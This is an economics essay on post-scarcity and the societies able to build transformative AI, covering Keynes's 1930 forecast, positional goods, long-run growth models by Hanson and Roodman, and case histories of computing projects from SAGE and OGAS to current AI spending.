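# Post-scarcity economics and the societies that could build advanced AI

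## What post-scarcity means and the three questions it raises about AI

Post-scarcity is a condition in which a society can meet everyone's material needs with little or no human labour. As early as 1848, John Stuart Mill wrote of a "stationary state" in which growth would stop and people would turn from getting ahead to the art of living. About a decade later, Karl Marx expected machines to free workers' time for science and the arts once capitalism had gone. The best-known depictions come from science fiction, such as the replicators in *Star Trek*, which make objects on request. Interest has grown again because artificial intelligence (AI) might take over mental work as engines took over heavy physical work, and machines that could do both could in principle run an economy with hardly anyone employed.

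Writers use "post-scarcity" in at least three senses, and many disputes about it come from switching between them. The literal sense is that nothing is scarce and people can have whatever they want. A more modest sense is that food, housing, medicine and other basics cost so little that a society can easily supply them to everyone. Some writers mean production without human labour. A society could meet everyone's needs without ending labour, for example if a rich country fed and housed everyone by taxing people who still worked full weeks. It could also end labour while some people went hungry, if a few families owned all the automated farms and factories.

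### Why economists reject the literal sense

Economists mostly dismiss the idea that nothing would be scarce, because of how they define "scarce". In *Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) describes economics as the study of behaviour as a "relationship between ends and scarce means which have alternative uses". A choice has an economic side only when someone wants several things, wants some of them more than others, lacks the means for all of them, and can put those means to more than one use. Manna from heaven may have been in short supply, but people who could neither trade it nor keep it had no decision to make about it. Air is so plentiful that one person's breath leaves no less for anyone else. Robbins even allowed that creatures with few enough wants could live in a world where every good was like air.

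Human beings would still face scarcity, if only because a day has twenty-four hours. Someone who wants to be both a philosopher and a mathematician, but cannot learn fast enough to be both, has to give up part of one ambition, however much money they have. The inputs of an automated economy also have competing uses. Land covered with solar panels cannot also be forest, and a computer designing drugs cannot do other work at the same time. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, Ikeuchi imagines a society in which AI and robots produce everything, but land, energy and rare metals still run short. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) similarly concludes that abundance would change which scarcity matters. Its example is Starbucks, which automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and went back to hiring more baristas per store. One company's change of mind is thin evidence about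 a whole economy, but it is a case of customers wanting the human part of a product for itself, and machines cannot make that part cheaper.

That leaves the two senses worth arguing about, cheap basics and production without labour.

### Keynes's forecast and what became of it

The British economist John Maynard Keynes made the most famous forecast of both during a world slump. His *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) observes that ordinary living standards hardly changed for some four thousand years up to about 1700. A good period might be 50 per cent better than a bad one, or at most twice as good. Then capital began to accumulate and inventions multiplied. Keynes reckoned that if capital grew by 2 per cent a year, the world would have about seven and a half times as much of it in a century, and technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent a year as well. He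 therefore predicted that the standard of life in what he called the progressive countries would be between four and eight times as high by 2030, provided there were no major wars and no major population growth.

Keynes expected higher output to lead to less work because he thought people could satisfy their absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. They would then prefer to spend their energies on something other than getting richer. He allowed that relative needs, which people feel only because satisfying them puts them above their neighbours, might be insatiable.

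Keynes proposed the fifteen-hour week more as a remedy for idleness than as an estimate of how much work the economy would still require, though people often remember it as the latter. He thought that people bred to strive would be miserable with nothing to do, and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". He therefore suggested three-hour shifts so that everyone could have a share of whatever work was left.

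Output has grown faster than Keynes forecast. For *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), Pecchi and Piga asked leading economists to assess his essay, and one of them, Fabrizio Zilibotti, checked the forecast against data on up to 127 countries from 1950 to 2000. Reaching eight times the 1930 level in a hundred years, the top of Keynes's range, takes growth of about 2.1 per cent a year. Zilibotti found that output per head grew by 2.9 per cent a year when each country's rate is weighted by population, and by 2.2 per cent when measured as growth in the world's average income. The two figures differ because doubling a poor country's output adds little to the world total, even though it greatly improves the lives of the people there. Both are above 2.1 per cent, and they cover the whole world, whereas Keynes was writing only about rich countries. Large gaps between regions remained, though, and in 2000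 output per head in sub-Saharan Africa was about 6 per cent of the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Keynes's forecast of working hours was much less accurate, and no country is near a fifteen-hour week. He had evidence of a trend, since hours per worker had fallen by almost 30 per cent between 1870 and 1930. After the Second World War they kept falling, but more slowly, and least of all in the United States. Our World in Data's *Working hours in wealthy countries have been reduced by half* puts the average worker in rich countries at 2,700 to 3,500 hours a year in the late nineteenth century and 1,300 to 1,800 recently, or roughly 25 to 35 hours a week.

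Keynes's prediction looks more accurate when work is measured over a whole lifetime. People now live longer and retire earlier, so work fills less of their time than the working week suggests. Crafts (2022), in *The 15‐Hour Week*, found that the hours a person in Britain could expect to spend over a lifetime on leisure and home production, which includes housework, rose by 58 per cent between 1931 and 2011. That is more than Keynes would have expected. Much of the gain came from longer retirement, and the need to save for retirement gives people a reason to keep working full weeks. Zilibotti's rough calculation is less favourable to Keynes. If Keynes had been right, work would take up 7.6 per cent of a person's waking life after the age of fifteen, but the actual figure around 2000 was about 14 per cent on European hours and 18 per cent on American ones.

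The working week stayed long, which is consistent with textbook theory. Higher wages let people afford more time off, but they also increase the income people give up for each hour off, and either effect can be larger. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, also writing for Pecchi and Piga, argue that Keynes was misled by the English gentlemen of his day, who lived on land and investments and so lost no income when they took an afternoon off. Most people who have become rich since then live on their skills and lose pay when they stop working. If machines did the work and people lived on a share of the proceeds, everybody would be in the gentlemen's position, and Keynes's forecast of leisure could come true.

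Other contributors point to the pleasures of work, to inequality, which raises the reward for getting ahead of one's colleagues, and to the stream of new products that Keynes did not foresee. Wealth alone does not determine whether a society takes its gains as leisure or as income. Joseph Stiglitz notes that Americans and the French worked similar hours in 1970, but that by 2000 Americans worked about 40 per cent more than the French. Economists disagree about whether taxes or tastes explain the gap.

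### Positional goods

Keynes set relative needs aside almost as soon as he had named them in the essay, and this may have been his most serious mistake there. The economist Fred Hirsch returned to them in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which popularized the term "positional good". A positional good is one that people value because others have less of it, such as rank or the best location. Routledge, the book's publisher, gives a Rembrandt and an elite private education as examples. Material goods are different because better methods can always produce more of them. The encyclopedia entry *Positional economy* gives the simplest example of a positional good, the presidency of a company, which not everyone there can hold however productive the company becomes.

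Hirsch's own definition, which Donald Hirsch's *Note Biografiche* quotes from the book, is somewhat wider. It covers anything scarce "in some absolute or socially imposed sense" and anything that gets worse as more people use it, like a road or a quiet beach. In both cases, what one person gains another loses. The usual image, which gives Shaharit's *If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better* (2016) its title, is a crowd watching a parade. Each person who stands on tiptoe gets a better view until everybody does it, and then they all see no better than before and are less comfortable.

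This helps to explain the long working week. Donald Hirsch, Fred Hirsch's son, describes two-earner couples in London competing for the same houses, road space and nannies. Once most households have two earners, a household with one falls behind, so the second job becomes a necessity. More output does not help these couples, because they spend the extra pay bidding for the same houses.

People want more than they need for reasons besides rivalry. They also want better medicine and goods that nobody had thought of a generation ago, and would want them even if they lived alone. Machines could in principle supply those, but they cannot give everyone a higher place, so positional goods are the main reason to expect people to keep wanting more amid abundance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that as AI drives down the cost of everything machines can do, the relative price of status,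 provenance and human connection will rise. How large this part of the economy will grow is a separate question. Philip Hirsch, another of the sons, who has worked for decades in South-East Asia, observed that competition over schooling has a longer history there than in richer Europe and North America. If rivalry does not depend only on income, a society may be able to influence how much of it there is.

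### Where AI comes in

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of some equally complete and permanent loss, and many of the people who study transformative AI fear that it carries such a risk, for instance because humans might lose control of it. Put next to the idea of post-scarcity, these terms give three questions:

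1. How do growth and material abundance shape a society that is able to build transformative AI?
2. Would an abundant society run lower existential risk in building it?
3. Which economic systems could last once machines supply most goods and most labour?

The last question requires two terms from economics. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as machines, can replace another, such as human work. In the volume that Pecchi and Piga edited, Robert Solow explains that when machines replace workers easily, profits take a growing part of income as capital accumulates, and wages rise more slowly. In the extreme case, robots make nearly everything, the labour share falls close to zero, and workers can live only if they own some of the capital. Keynes did not consider this possibility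 in his essay and assumed that workers grow richer as their country does.

A stable economic system has to pay for itself, give no group with the power to overturn it a reason to do so, and survive competition with other systems. For example, a country that taxes the owners of its machines and pays every citizen an income must raise enough tax each year to cover the payments. The owners, and whoever commands the army, must have more to lose than to gain by stopping them. The country must also be able to compete with a neighbour that pays its citizens nothing and spends the money on more machines. Ikeuchi points out that even if everyone receives an income, a gap in power may remain between the people who control the AI systems and those who merely have access to them. Such a country might therefore meet the first condition easily and still fail the second, leaving its citizens at the mercy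 of the few people who control the AI.

### Which comes first

All three questions depend on whether a society is already abundant when it builds advanced AI or becomes abundant because of it. Discussions of AI and abundance tend to skip this distinction.

Keynes had the first order in mind, though he wasn't thinking of AI. He expected abundance to come from compound interest and ordinary machinery. By one measure it has already come. Stiglitz, in his chapter for Pecchi and Piga, divided world output of $48 trillion by some six and a half billion people and got about $7,000 each, more than enough to end poverty. That conclusion depends on output holding up after the division, which is a large assumption. On this view, the world could end poverty by distributing what it already produces, without any new invention.

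Most recent writing assumes that advanced AI comes before abundance. Ikeuchi begins with a world in which AI has already made labour unnecessary, and MIT FutureTech asks what follows if advanced AI brings abundance. These are reasonable starting points, but they bear only on which systems could last. If AI brings abundance, it comes too late to affect how carefully people built the AI, though the hope of so large a prize could well make them hurry. If abundance comes first, the people who decide how fast to build AI are already secure, which may make them patient or may only give them more money to spend on the project.

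Which sense of post-scarcity can apply also depends on whether post-scarcity or advanced AI comes first. An economy that runs without human labour more or less requires transformative AI, so it cannot come before it, but cheap basics for everyone can. The questions about the society that builds AI, and about the risks it runs, are therefore mostly about meeting needs, while the question about lasting systems is mostly about labour. Today's rich countries fit neither order neatly. They are far richer than in Keynes's day, but their people still work long weeks, and some of these countries are already building advanced AI.

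No society has lived through either sequence to the end, so all the evidence is indirect. Economic historians have growth records spanning several growth modes, which are long periods, such as the farming and industrial eras, when the world economy doubled at a roughly steady pace. Case histories cover countries that tried to build advanced computing with very different amounts of surplus, meaning output left over after a society has met its members' basic needs. Surveys and experiments record how people behave when they have enough. Researchers use formal models to work out how growth affects risk and how automation affects wages, under assumptions that readers can inspect and reject. States that live on oil and other resources come closest to an economy that does not need its own people's work, although many hire foreign workers. So far, there is little besides argument to indicate whether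 a fully automated system would survive its rivals over the long run.

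## What the long record of economic growth suggests

Keynes described four thousand years in which ordinary living standards hardly changed, followed by a steep rise. Economists have since estimated world output much further back, and some have asked whether growth could jump again, as it did with farming and then with industry. The estimates are also evidence about how rich a society is likely to be when it builds transformative AI and whether it can expect to stay rich.

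### Hanson's three growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson made the best-known case that the growth rate could jump again. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he divided the past two million years into a few long growth modes, each with its own steady doubling time, and asked what would follow if the pattern continued.

Nobody measured world output before modern times, so Hanson started from a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had built from population figures in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.* (1998). De Long had estimates of income per head from 1820 onwards, and he noticed that until about the Second World War, the world's population grew faster when people were richer. Each extra percentage point of annual population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per head, in 1990 dollars. He used this relationship to estimate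 income per head in earlier centuries from population growth, then multiplied by population to get world output. He also added a further fourfold rise in income since 1800, because about three-quarters of spending now goes on goods that did not exist then. He admitted that the size of this adjustment was somewhat arbitrary.

In a May 2000 revision, Hanson kept most of De Long's series but replaced the population figures for dates before 10,000 BC. He used newer estimates of ten thousand people around two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and half a million around 750,000 BC. That gave him 54 data points.

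His first fit adds up several exponential curves. In such a sum, a tiny, fast-growing economy inside a large, slow one makes no visible difference for a long time, then makes up most of the total within a few of its own doublings. Four curves matched the data with an average error of 1.8 per cent. One of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matches no recognisable era and seems to be there only because a plain sum would otherwise make the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

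The second fit, which Hanson preferred, blends three modes with a formula that economists use for combining inputs:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the contributions of an old mode and a new one, and a sets how abruptly the new one takes over, with higher values making the switch sharper. When a is 1, the formula is ordinary addition. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which suggests that farming replaced hunting, as one would expect when the two compete for the same land and labour. For industry the estimate was 0.094, which implies a very gradual change. That makes sense if better farming freed workers for industry while industry supplied farmers with better technology.

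| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four curves | Doubling time, blend of three modes | When it became the largest part of the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years | about 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| (no clear era) | 58 years | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years | 2020 |

In the blended fit, the farming economy grew about 250 times as fast as the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 145 times as fast as the farming economy. Hanson rounds both figures to a hundred in his final abstract.

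If the world economy doubles every 15 years, or 780 weeks, a growth mode a hundred times as fast would double it about every eight weeks. The economy would then grow about ninetyfold in a year. Hanson's own figure was shorter, between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks, because he started from the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years and used the fitted speed-ups. In a later magazine article, IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he gave a week to a month, based on speed-ups of 60 to 250 times. Applied to a 15-year doubling time, those speed-ups actually give three weeks to three months.

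Hanson had less evidence for the date of the next jump. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming, and it has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by that count a new mode is overdue. Other ways of counting gave him dates from 2067 to 2120. He also refitted the blended model using only data up to 1900. The refitted model still gave industry a doubling time of 6.4 years, but it moved industry's arrival from 2020 to 2060, and he concluded that the method predicted speeds more reliably than dates.

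Robin Hanson was fairly modest about this prediction. In his abstract, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new growth mode within the next century. His magazine article opens by saying he expects such a change, but he wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the article had come out too bold.

### One accelerating curve

Other researchers see a single curve that has been getting steeper all along. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave this idea a simple model, in which more people produce more ideas. Output (Y) depends on technology (A), population (P) and a fixed amount of land:

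Y = A × P^α, with α between 0 and 1

Because the land is fixed, each additional person adds less output than the one before. Kremer assumed that population adjusts until income per head, Y/P, is at subsistence, so better technology ends up supporting more people at the same standard of living. If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. He also assumed that technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people who might think of something, g × P. Together these assumptions give

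growth rate of population = g × P / (1 − α)

A world with twice as many people therefore grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Total population matters because one person's use of an idea doesn't leave less of it for others.

Unlike in exponential growth, each doubling in this kind of growth takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a thousand years, the second takes five hundred and the third 250, so infinitely many doublings fit into two thousand years. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this type to world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968, and by 2020 the rate had fallen by half.

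David Roodman, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, fitted the curve to world output and added chance. The equation that Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, worked with is roughly

growth rate = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

In Roodman's model, the shocks represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions, whose effects last, and δ allows for steady decay. B measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy. If B is 0, growth is exponential, and if it is 1, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, as in Kremer's model. Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Without decay or shocks, each doubling of the economy would then take about a third less time than the last.

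Infinite output remained almost certain after Roodman added randomness, which he had hoped would make it only a possibility. Starting from the economy of 2019, the chance that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69. The median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95 per cent confidence range of 16 years either way. That range holds only if the equation is right. The date moves to 2060 if the fit includes estimates from before 10,000 BC and annual figures after 1950, and to 2175 if Roodman fits the curve to population instead of output.

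Roodman doesn't think output will become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, he takes the infinity in his model as a sign that the economy is unstable and that something the model leaves out will eventually take over. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. Steady growth puzzles him more than acceleration does. The standard models produce steady growth only because economists assume a constant rate of technical progress. If output also funds research and every other input to production, the models tend to explode or decay.

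### How much weight the record can bear

De Long's series can be read in two ways. Hanson found separate growth modes in it, while AI Impacts, in *Historical economic growth trends*, found that growth rates rose roughly in line with the size of the economy. When Hanson compared the two directly, his four exponentials had an average error of 1.8 per cent, against 10 per cent for the best single explosive curve, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model had eight adjustable numbers and an explosive curve needs only two or three, so his model should have fitted the data better.

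I find Roodman's test of his own model more telling.

He refitted the model at each date using only earlier data, then compared the next output figure with the model's predictions. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of those predictions, and all four readings since 1990 were low. This pattern suggests that the industrial revolution was a real break with the past, as Hanson argues, and that growth has since been steadier than a single accelerating curve allows. When the model is fitted to the whole series, output's position in the predicted range has fallen at every reading since 1960.

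Recent growth doesn't fit Hanson's model well either. His blended fit puts the midpoint of the change to industry in 2020. At the midpoint, the growth rate in his formula is the average of the old and new modes' rates, which means a doubling every twelve and a half years. On Roodman's figures, the world economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, or about 16 with De Long's allowance for new goods. Growth shows no sign yet of reaching a six-year doubling time. The 15-year doubling time in Hanson's first fit is closer to what happened, but that fit has industry growing less than 60 times as fast as farming.

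Both readings also rest on ancient figures that are largely guesses. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) calls the approach behind all six population datasets it considers "educated guess-work". The datasets mostly agree, but De Long warned that agreement doesn't make them correct, and Roodman points out that their compilers copied and adjusted one another's numbers.

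Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC looks like a mistake. It comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, but when Roodman multiplied the population density in that paper by the inhabited area, he got 9.65 million. Still, Hanson's doubling time of 224,000 years is close to what De Long's original series implies. That series has 125,000 people in one million BC and 4 million in 10,000 BC, which is five doublings in 990,000 years, or one about every 200,000 years. It is much harder to know whether growth was steady between those dates, as a growth mode requires.

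People who have studied economic history still disagree about whether growth rates rose with output from the start of farming to the twentieth century. Garfinkel, in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, questions whether they did. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, considers the data a "reasonable (though ambiguous)" fit with acceleration.

Even with perfect data, three modes would give only two speed-ups to generalise from. Hanson adds the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, but he grants that this isn't obviously growth in world product. The growth rate has changed enormously at least twice, which is good evidence that it can do so, but the record is very weak evidence for any particular number, such as eight weeks.

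### More people or richer people

Faster growth in total output does not necessarily make anyone richer. In a Malthusian regime, which Thomas Malthus described in his 1798 essay on population, the population grows as fast as output, so income per head stays near subsistence. With a better plough, farmers can feed more children, but more of those children survive to share the same land, and people end up about as poor as before. In De Long's series without the allowance for new goods, population rises more than a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500, from 4 million to 425 million, while income per head rises by only about half, from $344 to $512 a year.

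Those incomes can't prove that the regime existed, because De Long assumed something like it to calculate them. Body height is more independent evidence, since badly fed children grow up short. In an essay for Equitable Growth, De Long reports that heights showed no consistent trend between the invention of agriculture and the industrial age. De Long (2026) adds in *WEEK 2*, a page of notes for a graduate course, that people who gave up hunting and gathering for grain became shorter, sicker and more unequal. The first great speed-up in growth may well have left ordinary people worse off.

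Industry had the opposite effect. Between 1800 and 2000, population rose about sevenfold, yet income per head rose more than eightfold, even without counting new goods. Output grew faster than population partly because of the demographic transition, the change from high death and birth rates to low ones. Malani explains in *A brief history of the human population on Earth* that death rates fell first, so population shot up, and then fertility fell so far that world population is now approaching a peak. Women averaged 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

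The demographic transition broke the loop in Kremer's model, because extra output no longer leads to extra people. AI might restore it. If machines could do research and factory work, a richer world could build more of them, and they would produce more ideas and more output. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days or weeks. This loop would provide a mechanism for Hanson's short doubling times, which his curves alone do not. But the supply of workers could also keep up with output again, as it did under farming, and wages might fall even while the economy boomed.

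### Is abundance a brief exception?

Hanson thinks today's high incomes are temporary whatever happens with AI. In *This is the Dream Time*, an Overcoming Bias essay, he argues that most of our distant descendants will live near subsistence, as most of our ancestors did. He starts by arguing that growth can't continue indefinitely. An economy that doubled only once a century would grow by a factor of about 10^3000 in a million years, and our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms. At today's pace of doubling every 15 years, the economy would use up all those atoms in about 3,500 years, even if each one could somehow yield as much as the whole present world economy.

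The second step is that population can keep growing after output has slowed. Rich countries have small families on average, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, grow much faster. Suppose one person in ten thousand belongs to a group that doubles every 25 years while everyone else's numbers stay the same. That group would make up half the population after about 330 years. Hanson concludes that such groups will eventually outgrow the economy and bring income per head back down unless strong central controls prevent it. He adds that people would still be basically happy.

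The arithmetic is sound, but the second step depends on children keeping their parents' habits for many generations, and people do leave high-fertility groups or start having smaller families. It also depends on nobody restricting reproduction, and one reader commented on the essay that whoever is in charge will restrict it where it causes problems. Hanson's conclusion is about the very long run, and a period of abundance that is brief compared with a million years could still outlast every country that exists today.

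Hanson also argues in the essay that wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can act on false beliefs without suffering much. He worries that such beliefs could decide a few choices with permanent consequences, and his examples include nuclear weapons and "rampaging robots". He offers no measurements for the argument, but it is a reason to doubt that a rich society will automatically be careful. In a later post, *Dreamtime Drift*, also on Overcoming Bias, he says the subject of delusions distracted him from how fast culture itself was changing.

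The societies now building advanced AI have an unusually large surplus. If bare subsistence takes $400 a year per person, as in Roodman's data, De Long's income estimates imply that about a fifth of world output was surplus in 1500 and more than nine-tenths in 2000. The figure for 2000 is too high, because meeting basic needs by modern standards costs far more than $400, but the increase is still enormous. The surplus grew because output outgrew population for two centuries, after barely doing so for some ten thousand years. Those two centuries don't guarantee that the gap will last. AI could widen it by raising output, or close it by multiplying the workers who compete with people for an income.

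## Case histories of economies that tried to build advanced computing

Today's rich countries spend most of their surplus on things like houses, health care and holidays. Four twentieth-century attempts to build advanced computing, and the one now under way, give some evidence of how much surplus it needs and who has to control that surplus, neither of which growth records can show.

### Bombers, missiles and telephone bills

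The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first American general-purpose electronic computer. It hired the University of Pennsylvania in 1943 to build a machine for calculating artillery tables, and had spent nearly half a million dollars on it by the end of 1945. Much bigger orders came with the Cold War. The Air Force spent about $8 billion on SAGE, a network of computers and radar stations for detecting Soviet bombers, or about four times the cost of the wartime atomic bomb project before allowing for inflation. *Creating the Computer* (Flamm, 1988) found that SAGE and a guidance computer for the B-52 bomber brought in more than half of IBM's computing revenue in the 1950s.

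Military buyers also supported the chip industry when chips were most expensive. According to Tilton's *International Diffusion of Technology* (1971), the government bought every integrated circuit that American firms made in 1962, at an average price of $50. Missiles and spacecraft needed small, light electronics, and their builders would pay high prices for them. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling these orders. By 1968 the average price had fallen to $2.33, and the government was buying only 37 per cent of the output.

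The transistor, the basic component of chips, came out of a different kind of surplus. AT&T had a near-monopoly of American telephone service, and its regulators let it charge customers enough to cover research. Its laboratory, Bell Labs, could therefore work on problems that might take decades to pay off, and its physicists built the first transistor in December 1947. AT&T began selling licences to the invention for $25,000 in 1952. In 1956 it settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents free of charge and to stay out of the computer business. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) found that the free licences led to a lasting rise in innovation outside telecommunications, but had no effect within it, where AT&T could still shut out competitors.

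Much of this money was wasted, because by the time SAGE was complete, the main threat came from missiles, which it could not stop. But the United States was rich enough to absorb the loss, and it still benefited overall because the project had trained programmers and taught IBM to manufacture computers in quantity.

### The network that Soviet ministries blocked

The Soviet Union was poorer than the United States, but it could concentrate its resources. Sergei Lebedev's team in Kyiv had a working electronic computer by 1951, while the country was still rebuilding after the war. Later in the decade, the military began linking computers for air and missile defence, much as the Americans did.

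Soviet efforts to build civilian computer networks went badly from the start. *InterNyet* (Gerovitch, 2008) describes how Anatoly Kitov, an army computing specialist, proposed in 1959 that military computers should also do civilian economic calculations. The army removed him from his post. The mathematician Viktor Glushkov then spent two decades promoting a larger scheme, known by its Russian initials as OGAS, to manage the whole economy through one computer network. *How Not to Network a Nation* (Peters, 2016) describes a plan for a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices.

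Glushkov warned that OGAS would cost more than the Soviet space and nuclear programmes combined. He estimated that it would cost 20 billion roubles over about fifteen years and return 100 billion. Official Soviet national income was about 290 billion roubles in 1970, so its average annual cost would have been less than 0.5 per cent of that year's income. The Soviet state was then spending more than a tenth of its output on the military.

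The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, considered the plan on 1 October 1970. The two leaders most likely to support it, Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, were away. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, argued for something more modest, citing computers that switched henhouse lights on and off to make the hens lay more. The committee approved computers for individual enterprises and ministries but left out the national network that would have connected them.

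Gerovitch and Peters both blame the ministries, each of which drew power from information the others lacked. A common network would have exposed false reports and moved decisions elsewhere. The planning agency and the statistical agency also fought over which of them would run the system. In the end, ministries built their own computer systems, which mostly could not exchange data. Peters notes the irony that American researchers shared a state-funded network while Soviet officials competed like rival firms.

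Much of what historians know about the 1970 meeting comes from the recollections of Glushkov, who had lost the argument. Soviet hardware was unreliable, and nobody knows whether OGAS would have improved the economy if the ministries had let him build it. The government could have afforded the network, but the people who controlled the budget had good reasons of their own not to want it.

### Chile's telex machines

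Chile tried something similar with almost no money. *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011) describes how Fernando Flores, a young official in Salvador Allende's socialist government, wrote to the British management consultant Stafford Beer in July 1971. The government was nationalising factories faster than it could learn to run them. Beer designed Cybersyn, a system in which factories would send daily figures and a computer would flag anything unusual, so that managers could deal with it before the ministry had to.

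Beer's team had time on one mainframe computer. They used telex machines for the network, which sent typed messages over telephone-type lines, because the previous government had bought several hundred and left them in storage. By May 1973 the system at least partly covered about a quarter of the nationalised industries, and that quarter brought in half of the sector's revenue. The system was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike and the government used the telexes to find out where goods were short and which vehicles could still move. The famous operations room, with its seven futuristic chairs, never entered regular use. The armed forces overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973 and abandoned the project.

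The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Chile and the Soviet Union had about the same income per head in 1970, roughly a third of the American level. But the Soviet economy was 27 times as large. A computer network or a new kind of chip costs much the same to design whether ten million people pay for it or 240 million, so total surplus matters more than average income. Chile had too little surplus to go beyond a clever use of old equipment. No one can say how far Cybersyn would have got without the coup.

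### Japan's Fifth Generation

In 1982 Japan was rich and stable, and its companies made some of the world's best electronics. Its Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) set up a new institute in Tokyo to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason from stored knowledge and understand ordinary language. The big electronics firms lent it researchers. Over ten years the government spent about 54 billion yen (roughly $400 million), or less than 0.002 per cent of Japan's output each year.

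The institute built working machines, the largest with hundreds of processors performing logical inference in parallel, but hardly anybody wanted them. Its researchers had chosen special hardware for inference, while ordinary microprocessors, which sold in the millions, improved so quickly that the special machines lost their advantage. Logical rules also turned out to be a poor way of capturing what people know. In 1992 MITI offered the software to anyone for free.

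An earlier MITI project had gone much better. Between 1976 and 1980, MITI shared the cost of research on advanced memory chips with five companies, which paid more than half of the total of about 70 billion yen. Japanese firms later took the lead in memory. The companies knew what they would sell and had invested their own money, whereas in the Fifth Generation project they lent staff but made their commercial investments elsewhere. The comparison may be a little unfair, since better memory chips were a much easier target than machines that reason.

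The Japanese announcement alarmed American officials, who responded with a programme of their own. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes how the Pentagon's research agency spent about $1 billion on advanced computing and AI between 1983 and 1993. The programme did not produce machine intelligence either, because nobody yet knew how to build it and a larger surplus could not make up for that.

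### What the present frontier costs

Private companies now pay for most of the work. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent in a year. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. That is about 2.3 per cent of an American economy of roughly $32 trillion, though some of the money goes abroad and some has nothing to do with AI.

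National accounts give a better measure of what happens inside the United States. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre buildings at 2.5 per cent of American output in the third quarter of 2026, up from an average of 1.3 per cent from 2009 to 2024. The increase of about 1.2 percentage points is a fair estimate of AI's share. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts AI alone at about 0.8 per cent two quarters earlier. Juniewicz's research group, Epoch AI, attributes to AI only the spending on computers above its 2015 to 2022 trend, so both estimates count only spending above an earlier baseline.

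The research firm Gartner forecasts that the world will spend $1.563 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and $2.75 trillion on AI of every kind, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. These are 1.25 per cent and 2.2 per cent of world output, which is about $125 trillion. The lower figure is safer because the higher one partly double-counts infrastructure, which companies also help pay for when they buy AI software and services.

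Some past building booms were similar in size to the projected investment in AI. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projected that American AI investment would average 2.8 per cent of output a year up to 2032, compared with 2.4 per cent for railways after the Civil War and 1.1 per cent for electrification. A later version raised the projection to 3.63 per cent (EconoTimes, *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share*, 2026). Van Nieuwerburgh has since said that the historical figures come from different bases and that the railway estimate leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, so the claim that AI exceeds every earlier boom is uncertain. The claim also depends on companies finishing data centres that they have only planned.

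A single training run is still a small part of the total. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. They estimated that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost about $40 million, counting only the part of the hardware's value that training used up, and they expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. If costs kept growing at that pace from $1 billion in 2027, and the American economy grew by 5 per cent a year in current dollars, one run would take 1 per cent of national output by about 2034. Costs cannot keep growing this fast for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

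### The same bill in 1950 or 1980

An earlier society would have found today's spending much harder to bear. The share of income it would have needed is

share then = share now × (output now ÷ output then)

Adjusted for inflation, American output is about ten times its 1950 level and 3.4 times its 1980 level. World output is roughly 17 times its 1950 level and 4.5 times its 1980 level.

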